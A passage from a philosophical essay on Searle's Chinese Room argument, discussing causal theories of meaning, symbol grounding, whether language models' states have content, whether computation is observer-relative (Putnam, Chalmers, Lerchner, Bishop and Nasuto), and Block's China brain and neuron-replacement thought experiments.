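Fodor, whose commentary *Searle on what only brains can do* was printed with Searle's paper, thought that meaning depends on causal relations between symbols and the world. On a view of this kind, axiom 3 could be true because syntax alone is not enough for meaning, but a computer's symbols could still have contents if they also had the right causal connections. This view gives up strong AI, which Searle also said of the robot reply, but it still allows that machines could think.

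The harder problem is to say which causes determine the symbol's meaning. Many things besides hamburgers could produce the robot's symbol, such as a plastic hamburger in a restaurant window or a photograph on a menu. If the symbol means whatever causes it, then it means "hamburger or plastic hamburger or photograph of one", and the robot can never make a mistake. But a robot that reaches for the plastic hamburger has plainly made one. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Fodor proposed that the symbol means real hamburgers because they would cause it even if there were no plastic ones, whereas plastic ones cause it only because real ones do. This may not always work. A robot trained only on plastic hamburgers would also reach for real ones, and by the same reasoning its symbol would mean the plastic kind.

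Müller raises a similar difficulty with the word "gold", drawing on Putnam's later work. People's uses of the word are causally connected to gold, but also to jewellers' shops, chemistry textbooks and undiscovered fakes. Putnam came to think that picking out the right connection requires a speaker's desire to refer to that metal. But this desire is already about gold, so it cannot explain how a system with no contents gets its first one.

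Some contents seem to begin without a desire of that kind, so this may not be a serious problem for the robot. Churchland and Churchland point out that a certain echo signifies a moth to a bat, and that a small mound of fresh dirt signifies a gopher to a coyote. The bat does not need to have decided that the signals in its brain will refer to moths. Such signals helped its ancestors catch moths and survive. This is also a reason to say that the signals are about moths and not about pebbles that produce a similar echo, since catching pebbles did not help the ancestors survive. The bat may be born with these signals, which would fit Müller's argument that computationalism implies innate meaning. Even so, if evolution can give a signal its content without intending anything, perhaps an engineer's training procedure can too.

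Searle could reply that a signal can guide a bat's flight without the bat having any thought about moths. Causal theories explain why a thought is about one thing instead of another better than they explain why something is a thought at all. Hamburgers cause grease stains as well as thoughts, so being caused by a hamburger is not enough to make something a thought about one.

### Harnad's symbol grounding

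Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, edited *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* when Searle's paper arrived in 1979. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001) recalls that he was not especially impressed and took it for another tedious "Granny Objection" to the idea that people are computers. In the late 1980s he joined an internet discussion group to refute Searle, but he found the other objections to Searle so bad that he spent his time rebutting them instead. When he complained to Searle that they were really opponents, Searle replied that Harnad agreed with him on the essential point and should say so, and Harnad decided that this was true.

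Harnad thinks Searle found a weakness in computationalism that comes from one of its main attractions, the idea that the hardware doesn't matter. Normally nobody can check from the inside whether another being has a mind. But if understanding Chinese were purely a matter of being in the right computational state, Searle could get into that state by running the program himself, and he would then understand Chinese. He finds that running the program doesn't make him understand it. Harnad calls this way of checking "Searle's Periscope".

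Harnad thinks Searle claimed too much. He says the Chinese Room shows that thinking cannot be only computation, though it may still be partly computation. The argument does not show that researchers must study the brain, since there may be other ways to build a thinking machine. He also thinks it applies only to a test in which a purely computational machine exchanges letters with people. A stricter test would require a robot to do everything a person can do in the world, including naming and handling things.

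The periscope does not work on such a robot. A man can carry out a program, but he cannot do the work of a camera by following rules for symbols, because a camera has to respond to light. In Searle's answer to the robot reply, the camera sends him symbols, so something else has already turned the light into symbols. He is only one part of the robot, so his lack of understanding is no longer good evidence about the whole. Anyone who thinks something other than the man might understand in the original room will doubt the evidence there too. Harnad dismisses that possibility as ad hoc speculation, which seems too quick given examples like the virtual PDP-10.

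In 1990, Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols get their meanings. A dictionary does not answer this question because it defines words only with other words, so a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would not help the man in Searle's room. Some words must connect to things without relying on other words. Harnad proposes making this connection with neural networks that learn to categorize sensory input.

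A robot might learn to apply the symbol "hamburger" by seeing and touching many foods. Its network would learn which features separate hamburgers from hot dogs and buttered rolls, and the robot would attach the symbol to whatever has those features. Once it had also learned "cheese" this way, it could learn "cheeseburger" from the description "a hamburger with cheese", without having seen one. Most of its vocabulary could then come from descriptions, as most of a person's does.

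Harnad's proposal requires more than a causal link. A switch that closes whenever a hamburger lands on it is causally connected to hamburgers, but it also closes for a bag of sugar. Harnad's robot has to tell hamburgers from other things and act on them suitably, and both abilities have to agree with everything it says about them. Being able to correct mistakes also helps with the disjunction problem, since a robot that picks up the plastic hamburger and finds it hard can stop calling it a hamburger.

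The robot's symbols would no longer need an observer to connect them with hamburgers, and the man's idea of reading them as chess moves would no longer be worth considering. It is less clear that this is enough for thought. A machine on a production line can find burned hamburgers and push them off the belt, but few people would say it thinks about them. Harnad's robot is very different because it can also do everything else a person does. But Harnad does not claim that passing the test proves a robot has a mind, only that no better test is available.

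### Rapaport's web of symbols

Searle once asked whether anyone was willing to say outright that syntax is the same as semantics. Rapaport quotes the question at the start of his article and answers that he is willing.

Rapaport uses "syntax" broadly, for all the properties of a set of marks and all the relations among them. Semantics, in the usual sense, concerns relations between two sets, such as words and the things they stand for. If someone combines the two sets into one, the relations between words and things become relations within that set, so by his definition they are syntax.

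Rapaport gives this a psychological meaning. An actual hamburger can't be put into a mind, but seeing one produces a pattern of neuron firings that represents it. The word "hamburger" has its own pattern, of the same kind and in the same brain, and learning the word means connecting the two. A computer could likewise link a node for the word to a node that its camera activates. Rapaport thinks such connections are all there is to semantics for any thinker.

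The node for "hamburger" would also link to nodes for beef, buns, restaurants, hunger and thousands of other things. Its meaning in the system is its place in this network. SAM's restaurant script was a small piece of such a network, but SAM could not have determined whether a hamburger would float or fit in a coat pocket. On Rapaport's view, SAM needed many more connections of the right kind, and Searle is wrong to think that no number of them would be enough.

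Rapaport expects people to object that handling meaningless marks is not real understanding. He replies that explanations have to stop somewhere. A student may understand an unfamiliar notation by translating it into ordinary logic, and ordinary logic by relating it to situations in the world, but he must eventually reach something that he has just got used to and doesn't understand by translating it into anything else. Rapaport takes the phrase "got used to" from a remark, attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that people do not understand things in mathematics but get used to them.

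The reply shows that not all understanding can consist in translation, but not that the rest consists in handling symbols. A person who has got used to hamburgers has held and eaten them, and Searle would say that this gave him more than practice with symbols.

Rapaport's account also seems to depend on the causal links that the other two proposals use. It needs a node that represents an actual hamburger, and he says this node is the end result of seeing or smelling one. If the node did not come from perception, it would be just another mark. He presents his solution as a combination of the robot reply and the systems reply. His claim that syntax is enough is therefore less radical than it sounds. His larger set does not include the relation between the node and the hamburger on the plate, because the hamburger is still outside the head.

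Searle's question about chess would apply to a web without any such links. Rapaport himself notes that someone can give a formal system entirely different meanings by choosing a different set of things for it to describe. In a small web, a node linked to "bun" by "comes in a" and to "restaurant" by "comes from a" could mean a hamburger, but it could equally mean a letter that comes in an envelope from a post office. More links will rule out the letter but not every alternative, since it is always possible to number the nodes and treat the whole web as a description of complicated relations among the numbers. A link to a camera gives a reason to interpret the node as a hamburger rather than a number, because numbers do not reflect light.

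### Contents in language models

Language models are neural networks trained to predict how a text continues. A person with a pencil could in principle do their arithmetic, so Searle's argument applies to them as much as it did to the networks of 1990. They also encode a vast number of relations among words, which is what Rapaport asks for, apart from perception. A model that has learned only from text cannot pick out a hamburger on a table, so by Harnad's standard its word "hamburger" is not grounded.

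Much of the text that language models learn from describes thoughts. People write that they are hungry, believe it will rain or regret ordering the hamburger. A model can learn to continue such sentences without being hungry or believing anything about the weather, so its reports about itself are poor evidence of its internal states. But this does not show that those states lack content. They are produced by training, are distinct from the descriptions in the training text, and help determine what the model writes next.

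The text also gives the model an indirect causal link with hamburgers, because the people who wrote it had seen and eaten them. A similar link lets a reader who has never seen a dodo think about dodos, although he can also build on his experience of other birds. A model trained only on text has no such experience to build on. It is unclear whether this stops its states from being about hamburgers or only makes its grasp of them poorer.

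The best evidence that a model's states have contents of their own would come from studying those states. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that occurred whenever a text was about hamburgers, in English or Chinese, whether or not it used the word. Suppose also that when they suppressed the pattern, the model could no longer work out what the man in Schank's story had ordered but otherwise worked as before. Searle's onlooker could still read the pattern as a prediction about the stock market, but that reading would explain nothing about what the model does.

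It would be harder to decide whether such a pattern was about hamburgers or only about the way people write about them, because the two nearly always go together in a model that handles only text. If a model that also receives photographs showed the same pattern when given an unlabelled photograph of a hamburger, it would be less plausible that the pattern was only about writing.

None of this would show that a model was conscious. A sleeping person still believes that hamburgers contain meat, although he isn't thinking about hamburgers, so a state can have content without being conscious at the time. Some conscious states, such as a vague anxiety, have no content.

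Like Dennett, Harnad thinks the Chinese Room is about consciousness. The man can tell by introspection whether he consciously understands Chinese, but not whether a state he is unaware of has content. Harnad adds that unconscious states count as mental only in a being that is otherwise conscious, so a toaster's states are not mental. If he is right, a language model could have states that are about hamburgers, in the sense of the causal theories, without having any thoughts. Someone who rejects this condition can count such states as thoughts, and the man's report that he understands nothing would not be evidence against this view.

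## Whether computation exists only in the eye of an observer

People who dispute what a computer's symbols mean assume that it has symbols. Searle assumed this too until 1990, when he gave his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He argued that a thing's physical properties don't make it a symbol, and that a voltage in a circuit is a 1 or a 0 only because somebody treats it that way.

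Searle's target was cognitivism, his name for the view that the brain is a digital computer. People can accept cognitivism and still reject strong AI if they think that brain processes are computations but that a mind needs more than a program. Searle asked what sort of fact about a brain could make it a digital computer.

### The wall that runs WordStar

A home computer contains parts at different voltages but no 0s or 1s. Engineers treat one voltage as a 1 and another as a 0. Searle pointed out in 1980 that toilet paper and stones would also do, and he later cited the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who wrote that pigeons trained to peck could work as a Turing machine. Defenders of computationalism see nothing odd in this, since a carburettor can also be made of brass or steel. Searle replies that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made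 of, whereas a computer needs only states that someone can label 0 and 1.

If a physical system runs a program whenever some pattern in it has the program's formal structure, everything is a computer. Searle's example is the wall behind him. He says that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. On the standard definition of computation, then, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs. Calling the brain a computer would tell us nothing about it, because a stomach and the state of Kansas would be computers too.

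Searle thinks the wall example reflects a deeper problem, which is that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". A wall has its mass whether or not anyone weighs it, but he thinks being a 1 is what he calls observer-relative, like being a chair. A rock might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as one only for people who sit on it or regard it as a chair. Scientists could likewise find a pattern in a brain that matches a program step by step, but the brain would be running the program only relative to someone who interpreted the pattern that way.

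Searle concedes that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states. He says programmers and engineers already regard such cases as a quirk of Turing's original definitions. But he thinks computation would remain observer-relative under the tighter definition, so excluding the wall is not enough to answer him.

### What changed after 1980

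Searle meant the Chinese Room to show that a computer has syntax but no semantics. In 1990 he argued that it does not even have syntax apart from the people who use it, and said he should have seen this ten years earlier. He also withdrew the one causal power he had allowed formal properties in 1980, the power to produce the next stage of the program. He argued that the 0s and 1s have no causal powers because they "do not even exist except in the eyes of the beholder".

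Searle thinks cognitivism lacks a clear sense, like the question of whether the brain is an abacus or a book. He does not conclude that it is false.

Searle argues that whether something runs a program depends on how people interpret it. If he is right, being in pain cannot consist in running a program, because a woman in pain is in pain however other people interpret her neurons. This argument against strong AI does not need the Chinese Room.

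The Chinese Room argument is unaffected if computation exists only in the eye of an observer. Searle holds that a person who consciously follows rules is following them regardless of what any observer thinks, so the man in the room has a program in a way that a desktop computer does not. In 1980 Searle said that Schank's computer had nothing that he lacked in the room. On his 1990 view, it had less than he did, because it had a program only relative to an observer.

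### One gate, two functions

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) illustrates observer-relativity with an example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. The example is a real electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The output is at 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and at 0 volts otherwise.

| First input | Second input | Output | If 5 volts means 1 | If 0 volts means 1 |
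|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

Suppose a gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If an engineer lets 5 volts mean 1 and 0 volts mean 0, the gate computes AND, which outputs a 1 only if both inputs are 1. If 0 volts means 1 instead, the same gate computes OR, which outputs a 1 if at least one input is 1. Müller's XOR gate had a single table of 0s and 1s that people could read as logic or as arithmetic, but this gate's table itself depends on which voltage the reader takes to mean 1.

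Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that larger circuits allow fewer consistent readings. Some circuits compute the same function when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped between the two voltages. A full adder, for example, adds three binary digits and gives the result as two digits. If its inputs are at 5, 5 and 0 volts, its first output is at 5 volts and its second at 0. If 5 volts means 1, it has added 1, 1 and 0 to get 10, which is binary for two. If 0 volts means 1, it has added 0, 0 and 1 to get 01, which is one. Both sums are correct, as they are for every other set of inputs.

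### Putnam's four states

Putnam compared minds to machine tables in the 1960s. In a 1988 appendix to *Representation and Reality*, he used a construction with states of this kind to argue against his earlier view.

Imagine a stone cooling after sunset. At four successive moments it is in the physical states p1, p2, p3 and p4, each a little cooler than the one before. Now take a simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B. To make the stone run it, someone only has to define A as "p1 or p3" and B as "p2 or p4":

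| Moment | State of the stone | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 | A |
| 2 | p2 | B |
| 3 | p3 | A |
| 4 | p4 | B |

Each state of the stone led to the next, so it seems that A led to B and B led back to A. Block's two-state machine does the same when it receives a series of 1s. If A is instead "p1 or p2" and B is "p3 or p4", the same stone goes through A, A, B, B. Any other sequence of A and B is possible too, because the stone never repeats a state, so no state ever needs both letters.

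With enough states, the stone would run through the steps of a program for understanding Chinese. Bishop builds on this in his "Dancing with Pixies" argument, which holds that if running the right program is enough for consciousness, and rocks run every program, then every rock is conscious. He takes this as a reason to reject computationalism.

### Chalmers's conditions

In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers replied that Putnam's standard for when a physical system implements, or carries out, an abstract computation was too weak. The system must go through the right sequence of states, and it must also be one that would have made the right transitions in other circumstances. WordStar puts a "k" on the screen when the user presses K, and it would have put a "j" there if the user had pressed J. Putnam's stone fails this test because, if someone had picked it up after p2 and warmed it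 in his hand, it might have entered a state that is neither A nor B.

Chalmers saw that this condition does not exclude enough. Suppose the stone contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. An observer could define A and B as long lists of clock times and dial positions, with a separate dial position for each state in which the machine might have started. The machine would then have gone on correctly if it had started in B, even though the clock only ticks and all the ingenuity is in the observer's lists.

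He therefore also required the physical system to have separate, interacting parts. If a program has a thousand memory locations, the system needs a thousand matching parts, and each must respond to the others as the program requires. The stone with the clock cannot meet this condition, because every "memory location" would be another description of the same clock and dial.

The wall fails these conditions, as the stone does. It has many separate parts, but its molecules do not affect one another as the parts of WordStar do, and nothing a typist does to the wall would produce the right changes in them. Chalmers accepts that every object carries out some very simple computation, but the argument about conscious rocks needs the stronger claim that every object carries out every computation, which he denies.

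But the gate has separate inputs and a separate output, and its table covers all four combinations of voltages, including any that never occur. So it meets the conditions for AND under one labelling and for OR under the other.

### Computing as a job

The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski explain computation in terms of mechanisms instead of mappings. A mechanism consists of organised parts that do something together, as a heart's chambers and valves pump blood. On their accounts, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to compute. Piccinini says that the system must handle digits, by which he means states that its own parts distinguish, whether or not those states stand for anything. Miłkowski says that natural selection can give living things their functions, so a brain could compute without anyone having designed or interpreted it.

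The wall and the stone fail this test because neither has the function of processing digits. The gate passes again, and nothing in its mechanism makes it an AND gate rather than an OR gate.

A mechanist can reply that nothing needs to settle whether the gate computes AND or OR. "The output is high only when both inputs are high" and "the output is low whenever at least one input is low" state the same fact about the gate, though the first suggests AND and the second suggests OR. The example shows that the names "AND" and "OR" depend on a choice of labels, but it gives no reason to think that the gate's behaviour does.

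It is harder to say where low ends and high begins. Suppose a different gate outputs the average of its two inputs, each of which is at 0 or 10 volts. The output is then 0, 5 or 10 volts. If 5 volts counts as low, the gate computes AND. If 5 volts counts as high, it computes OR, even though nobody has swapped the labels. In a working machine, however, the output feeds another component, which determines what counts as high. A relay that closes at 7 volts will close only when both inputs are high, and one that closes at 3 volts will close when at least one is. If the gate isn't connected to anything, there may be no answer, but it isn't computing anything either.

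### Who reads the zeros and ones?

Searle accuses cognitive scientists of the homunculus fallacy, the mistake of explaining what a person does by tacitly putting a little person inside the head. David Marr, for example, described vision as a process that turns a flat image on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world, and Searle asks who reads that description.

Dennett answers by replacing the clever little person with a team of stupider ones. To multiply 6 by 8, one member adds 6 to itself seven times. Others convert the numbers to binary for the addition, and the members at the bottom only print a zero or erase a one. These last jobs need no intelligence, so a switch can do them. Searle replies that somebody must still treat the switch's states as zeros and ones.

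A relay that closes at 7 volts does so whether or not anyone reads the voltage as a one. Searle accepts that physical effects of this kind are enough to make something a thermostat. He therefore needs to explain why a large arrangement of relays would require someone to interpret it when each relay works without that.

Searle also compares the visual system to a nail. Nobody thinks a nail computes how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, and he says the visual system computes no more than the nail does. But a nail differs physically from a pocket calculator. The calculator has separate parts whose states vary with the two numbers entered and together determine the result, while the nail has no separate parts for force and density. Neuroscientists can investigate which of the two the visual system resembles, so cognitivism looks like an ordinary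 empirical claim, though Searle denies that it is one.

Computer users often say that pressing a key had a certain result because the machine was running the text editor vi and not its rival emacs. Searle admits that this is a puzzle, because it sounds like a causal explanation. He answers that the explanation refers to the hardware and the programmer's intentions, and is like explaining why a book begins with happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. This seems wrong about the editors, because a machine with vi in its memory is in a different physical state from one with emacs, and would respond differently to the key even if a freak lightning strike had put the program there.

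### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) gives the most detailed recent version of the argument. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, which lists the paper under 10 March 2026, but he says the conclusions are his own. He writes about consciousness, a narrower subject than Searle's, and wants to refute computational functionalism, the view that experience arises from a system's abstract causal pattern, whatever the system is made of.

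He starts from the usual definition of implementation. A physical state p changes into p′, and a computational state A is followed by A′. A mapping f connects the two levels, so that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. With 5 volts as 1, for example, p could be two inputs at 5 volts, which f maps to "1 and 1", and p′ an output at 5 volts, which f maps to "1". The system implements the computation if the physical change always matches the computational one in this way. Lerchner then argues as follows:

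1. The abstract states are concepts, such as the concept of red.
2. Concepts come from experience. A creature meets many red things and extracts what they have in common. A program that sorts data into clusters finds only a dense region in the data, which is not yet a concept.
3. The concepts therefore exist only in the creature that formed them, and so does the mapping from the machine's states to the concepts. Lerchner calls this creature the mapmaker, because "observer" sounds too passive.
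4. Physics can provide stable states, such as a transistor that stays at 5 volts. Only a mapmaker can turn them into an alphabet such as 0 and 1, a step he calls alphabetization.
5. Computation therefore presupposes a conscious mapmaker and cannot be what produces consciousness in the first place.

On his view, physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. Functionalists reverse this order by trying to derive consciousness from computation. He says the mapmaker is the whole living organism, not a homunculus (a reader inside the brain).

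The argument has a problem at its first step. In the definition of implementation, A is a state of a program, such as state P of Block's machine. The machine can be in P without anyone having formed a concept from experience, because P is just a place in a pattern. The definition also requires only that a suitable mapping exist, not that anyone have it in mind. The mapping from planets to their numbers of moons, for example, assigned two to Mars before anyone existed to count them.

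The fifth step has a further problem. People need concepts, and presumably consciousness, to describe a computation, but they also need them to describe digestion, and animals digested food long before anyone had a concept of it. Lerchner has to show that computation, unlike digestion, cannot happen until someone describes it.

Lerchner uses alphabetization, the grouping of physical states into symbols, to argue that computation depends on an observer. He points out that a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation, which he says is because the mapmaker has counted the two voltages as one symbol. Engineers did design the circuit to treat the two voltages alike. But once it is built, the next transistor responds in nearly the same way to both, and later stages remove the remaining difference. The circuit would keep doing this even if everyone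 forgot what the symbols were.

He also has an argument against Piccinini, the melody paradox. One sequence of voltages could represent a tune, the same tune backwards, or a stream of stock prices, so the voltages alone do not determine what they represent. Searle gives a similar example, in which onlookers read the Chinese symbols as chess moves or market predictions. Piccinini can accept this conclusion because his account does not require digits to represent anything.

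### Simulated hearts and robots with sensors

Lerchner distinguishes simulation from instantiation, much as Searle distinguished simulation from duplication. Instantiating a process means reproducing its physical dynamics, not just tracking it with symbols. Lerchner uses Searle's example of photosynthesis and adds that of a mechanical heart. He says it pumps blood but does not release hormones as a living heart does, so it reproduces only part of what the organ does.

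A mechanical heart does not produce the hormones that a natural heart does, but it really pumps blood, and a patient can live on it. A functionalist thinks conscious experience is like the pumping, while Lerchner thinks it is more like the whole organ. The example does not show which of them is right.

Lerchner also argues that what a computer's symbols mean has no effect on the machine. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, and it would switch in the same way if the symbols stood for nothing. But a neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold, and Lerchner still believes that a person's pain can make them say "I am in pain", since the pain is physical. A functionalist can say the same of a machine's pain, if that pain consists of physical states organised in a certain way.

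Lerchner expects some readers to answer that a robot's sensors would make the difference. He divides what happens in a robot into three stages:

1. A sensor turns heat, for example, into a voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a number.
2. The program calculates new numbers from it.
3. Motors turn the new numbers into movement.

Only the middle stage is computation, and it works entirely on numbers written in an alphabet that engineers chose. Lerchner grants that sensors can connect symbols with things in the world, as Harnad wanted, but he denies that this produces experience. He calls the belief that it does the transduction fallacy. The same objection applies to neural networks that go straight from camera images to motor commands, because they still calculate with numbers in a fixed format. He says analogue chips wouldn't help either, because someone would have to decide which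 electrical charge counts as the result.

This is essentially Searle's answer to the robot reply, with engineering details added. Lerchner adds that a weather model does not become the atmosphere when someone connects it to live instruments. That is true, but the claim is that a robot with a thermometer might come to feel heat, as a person does when their skin sends signals to the brain, not that it would become heat. Engineers' calibration of the converter does not settle the matter either, because evolution did something similar for the nerves in the skin.

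Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution. So even if his argument works, it shows only that a program would not be what made a computer conscious. He also claims that digital architectures are "precluded from becoming moral patients" (beings whose interests matter morally). To support this, he would have to show that the chips themselves lack the right constitution, but he says only that nobody has a reason to think they have it.

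### Replies to Lerchner

Some functionalists say that consciousness emerges from complex computation as wetness emerges from water molecules. Lerchner answers that wetness comes from how the molecules interact, whereas a description does not become the thing it describes by getting more complex. But most functionalists ascribe consciousness to a running machine, whose parts also interact.

According to Bishop and Nasuto, Seraphina Astra, an independent scholar, has accused him of arguing in a circle. The accusation seems fair for at least his first two steps. Someone who thinks a machine could acquire concepts by computing will reject the premise that every concept comes from conscious experience, and without it the mapmaker need not be conscious.

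Bishop and Nasuto, citing an analysis by Ganesh, reply that the functionalists are the ones arguing in a circle. Everything that people confidently regard as conscious has both a living body and a brain that a functionalist would call a computer. No observation separates the two, so anyone who counts a machine as conscious because of its computations has already assumed functionalism. This is a good point about the evidence, but it applies equally to Bishop and Nasuto, who believe that consciousness depends on metabolism. If computation and metabolism always occur together in the known cases, those cases cannot show that consciousness depends on metabolism rather than computation.

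The philosopher Ron Chrisley objects that computation might contribute to consciousness even if it is not enough by itself. He compares it to a McLaren in a Grand Prix. The car does not guarantee victory, since the team also needs a good driver and a good strategy, but it may still be essential to winning. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical car helps to win the race, not the description "McLaren". In their view, "computation" is likewise just a description, and the physical processes it describes produce all the effects.

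A car's name is the wrong comparison for computation, because painting out the name would not slow the car down. A program is more like the shape of the car's wings. Changing that shape would slow the car down, and changing one instruction in a program changes what the machine does.

### Bishop and Nasuto on mechanisms

Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner but do not think his main ideas are new. They trace these ideas to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in the 1930s that the map is not the territory, and to Searle's 1980 remarks about simulated storms and his answer to the robot reply. They also draw on Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who argued in 1986 that what a computer is doing depends on how people use it. Bishop's example is a chess program that also controls a strip of coloured lights in an art installation. Whether the program is playing chess or making art depends on the people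 around it, although the order of its states does not.

They mainly add an attack on the mechanistic accounts. They credit these philosophers with tying computation to real mechanisms, but think an observer is still necessary, for three reasons.

Bishop and Nasuto argue that if a brain and a chip perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that both share, and someone then has to decide which physical systems belong to it. But the same is true of storms, since no two consist of the same molecules, and of metabolism, which differs chemically between a bacterium and a whale. Bishop and Nasuto also describe how *Stentor*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system, learns to stop contracting when something touches it repeatedly. They insist that this learning is just the chemistry in the cell and does not depend on an observer, even though animals with brains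 also learn to ignore things. A mechanist can likewise say that the computing is just the electronics.

They argue against Miłkowski that natural selection does not favour one computational description of an organ over the others. An evolved mechanism that worked like the gate would have helped its owner survive equally well whether we called it AND or OR. This is correct, but both names describe the same pattern of behaviour, and natural selection could favour that pattern.

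Finally, Bishop and Nasuto criticize David Kaplan and Carl Craver's rule that the parts of a good computational model should correspond to parts of the mechanism it explains. They say that following the rule makes a better map but doesn't turn the map into the territory. No one needs to claim that it does. If a map shows a river with two bends and travellers keep finding the bends where the map puts them, the river has two bends. When a computational model fits a mechanism that closely, it is probably because the mechanism has the structure in the model. The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai's slogan for this view is that a mechanism, unlike a map, doesn't need a mapmaker.

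### From the description to the machine

Searle, Lerchner, and Bishop and Nasuto all argue that because our description of a machine depends on us, what the machine does also depends on us. But a mountain's height is the same whether we give it in metres or in feet.

The gate works in the same way. Suppose it is part of a burglar alarm. One input is at 5 volts when the door is open, the other is at 5 volts when the owner has switched the alarm on, and the bell rings when the output reaches 5 volts. An engineer who takes 5 volts to mean 1 will call the part an AND gate, while a colleague who takes it to mean 0 will call it an OR gate. Both will predict that the bell rings only if someone opens the door while the alarm is on, because the circuit behaves the same way whichever name is right.

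In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle considered a similar reply, that the 0s and 1s are only a convenient shorthand and what matters is a system's physical states and the transitions between them. He answers that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role that someone assigns to it. An observer does assign the roles in Putnam's stone, by drawing up a list, but the gate in the alarm has its role because of the wires that connect it to the door, the switch and the bell.

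Searle's view is more plausible for words that refer to people's purposes. "Word processor" and "payroll program" are like "chair", because a machine that nobody had made or used for writing would not be a word processor. Perhaps "computer" sometimes works like this too. He is also right that a definition of computation that counts a wall as a computer is useless for explaining the mind, and in 1990 he could fairly complain that the people who relied on the idea had not agreed on a better definition.

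The better definitions of computation require a defender of strong AI to change his claim. He can no longer say that a mind needs only the right formal symbols, because an observer can find formal symbols anywhere. He has to say that a mind needs parts that affect one another in the right way, and would also do so in cases that never arise, which is a claim about the causal organisation of a physical thing. This claim also avoids a problem with the gate. If engineers swapped the labels 0 and 1 throughout a computer that simulated a brain, every AND in their diagrams would become an OR, and the machine might seem to be running two different programs at once. The defender does not have to credit it with two minds, because swapping the labels does not change its causal organisation.

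## Whether copying the brain's causal organisation copies thought

Searle says that a thinking machine would need internal causal powers equal to the brain's. A defender of thinking machines can accept this and reply that the brain's powers come from the way its parts affect one another, so a machine whose parts affected one another in the same way would have them too. In 1990 Searle allowed that a thinking machine might be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and in a letter to The New York Review of Books he denied holding that being made of transistors would prevent a computer from being conscious.

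The reply could be right about thought and wrong about consciousness, or the other way round. Searle links the two, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject the link can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be conscious without understanding any language. Most of the cases philosophers discuss here are about consciousness, even when they describe them as being about the mind in general.

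### The population of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined a system organised like a human mind, in which an artificial body is linked by radio to everyone in China, then about a billion people. Each person has one small job, taken from a machine table for a human mind. Satellites display a letter, visible to everyone, that gives the current state of the whole system. One person might wait until the letter is G and a certain signal arrives, then press a button and change the letter to M. While everyone does their job, the body behaves as a person would.

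Block doubted that this system would have any mental states, especially experiences such as pain. If it has none, functionalism is false, because the system has the functional organisation that functionalists say is sufficient for mental states. But his evidence is mainly that the idea of a nation being in pain seems absurd. An observer small enough to walk around inside a brain would not see anything that looked like pain either.

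People often retell the story with one citizen for each neuron. In Block's version the citizens stand for entries in a machine table, and the whole system has only one state at a time, the letter on the satellites. A brain has billions of neurons, each with its own state and each affecting others. Block's nation therefore copies a person's behaviour without copying the brain's causal organisation, and someone who thinks a mind depends on that organisation can agree with Block that the nation has none. They would find it harder to deny a mind to a nation with one citizen per neuron.

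### Chips that do the demon's work

In his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing the cells of a person's brain one by one with chips, each giving the same output for the same input as the cell it replaced. Pylyshyn thought that on Searle's view the person would probably keep speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. He found this astonishing, and asked whether Searle would test for intentionality by chemical analysis of brain tissue.

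Pylyshyn also noticed that the man who memorises the rules for Chinese has an ordinary human brain but, according to Searle, understands no Chinese. So a brain's material is not enough for understanding, and what the material is doing must matter too. Searle can accept this, because the man's neurons do not behave like those of a Chinese speaker. But he then has to explain why anything beyond the neurons' effects on one another matters.

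Haugeland's demon, who carries signals between a woman's neurons, makes that harder to explain. Searle had already accepted that she thinks. In 1982, after the philosopher Steven Savitt had returned to the example, he granted that a Chinese speaker whose broken connections the demon makes good understands Chinese. The demon's help could presumably come from chips instead, and the chips could then take over more and more of the work:

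1. A chip detects that one neuron has fired and stimulates the next.
2. The chip also adds up the signals that reach a neuron, and makes the neuron fire when the total is high enough.
3. The chip sends its signals straight to the other chips. The neuron still fires, but nothing depends on its firing.
4. A surgeon removes the neuron.

The woman's speech stays the same throughout. Searle could say that her understanding fades gradually, without having to say exactly when it disappears. But if she still understands Chinese when the neurons fire to no effect and stops when the surgeon removes them, her understanding depended on something that made no difference to anything else she did. If she stops understanding earlier, she does so while every neuron is still firing at the usual time, merely because something else now passes the signals on.

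Searle could also say that nobody knows what would happen, though he was not so cautious about the water pipes.

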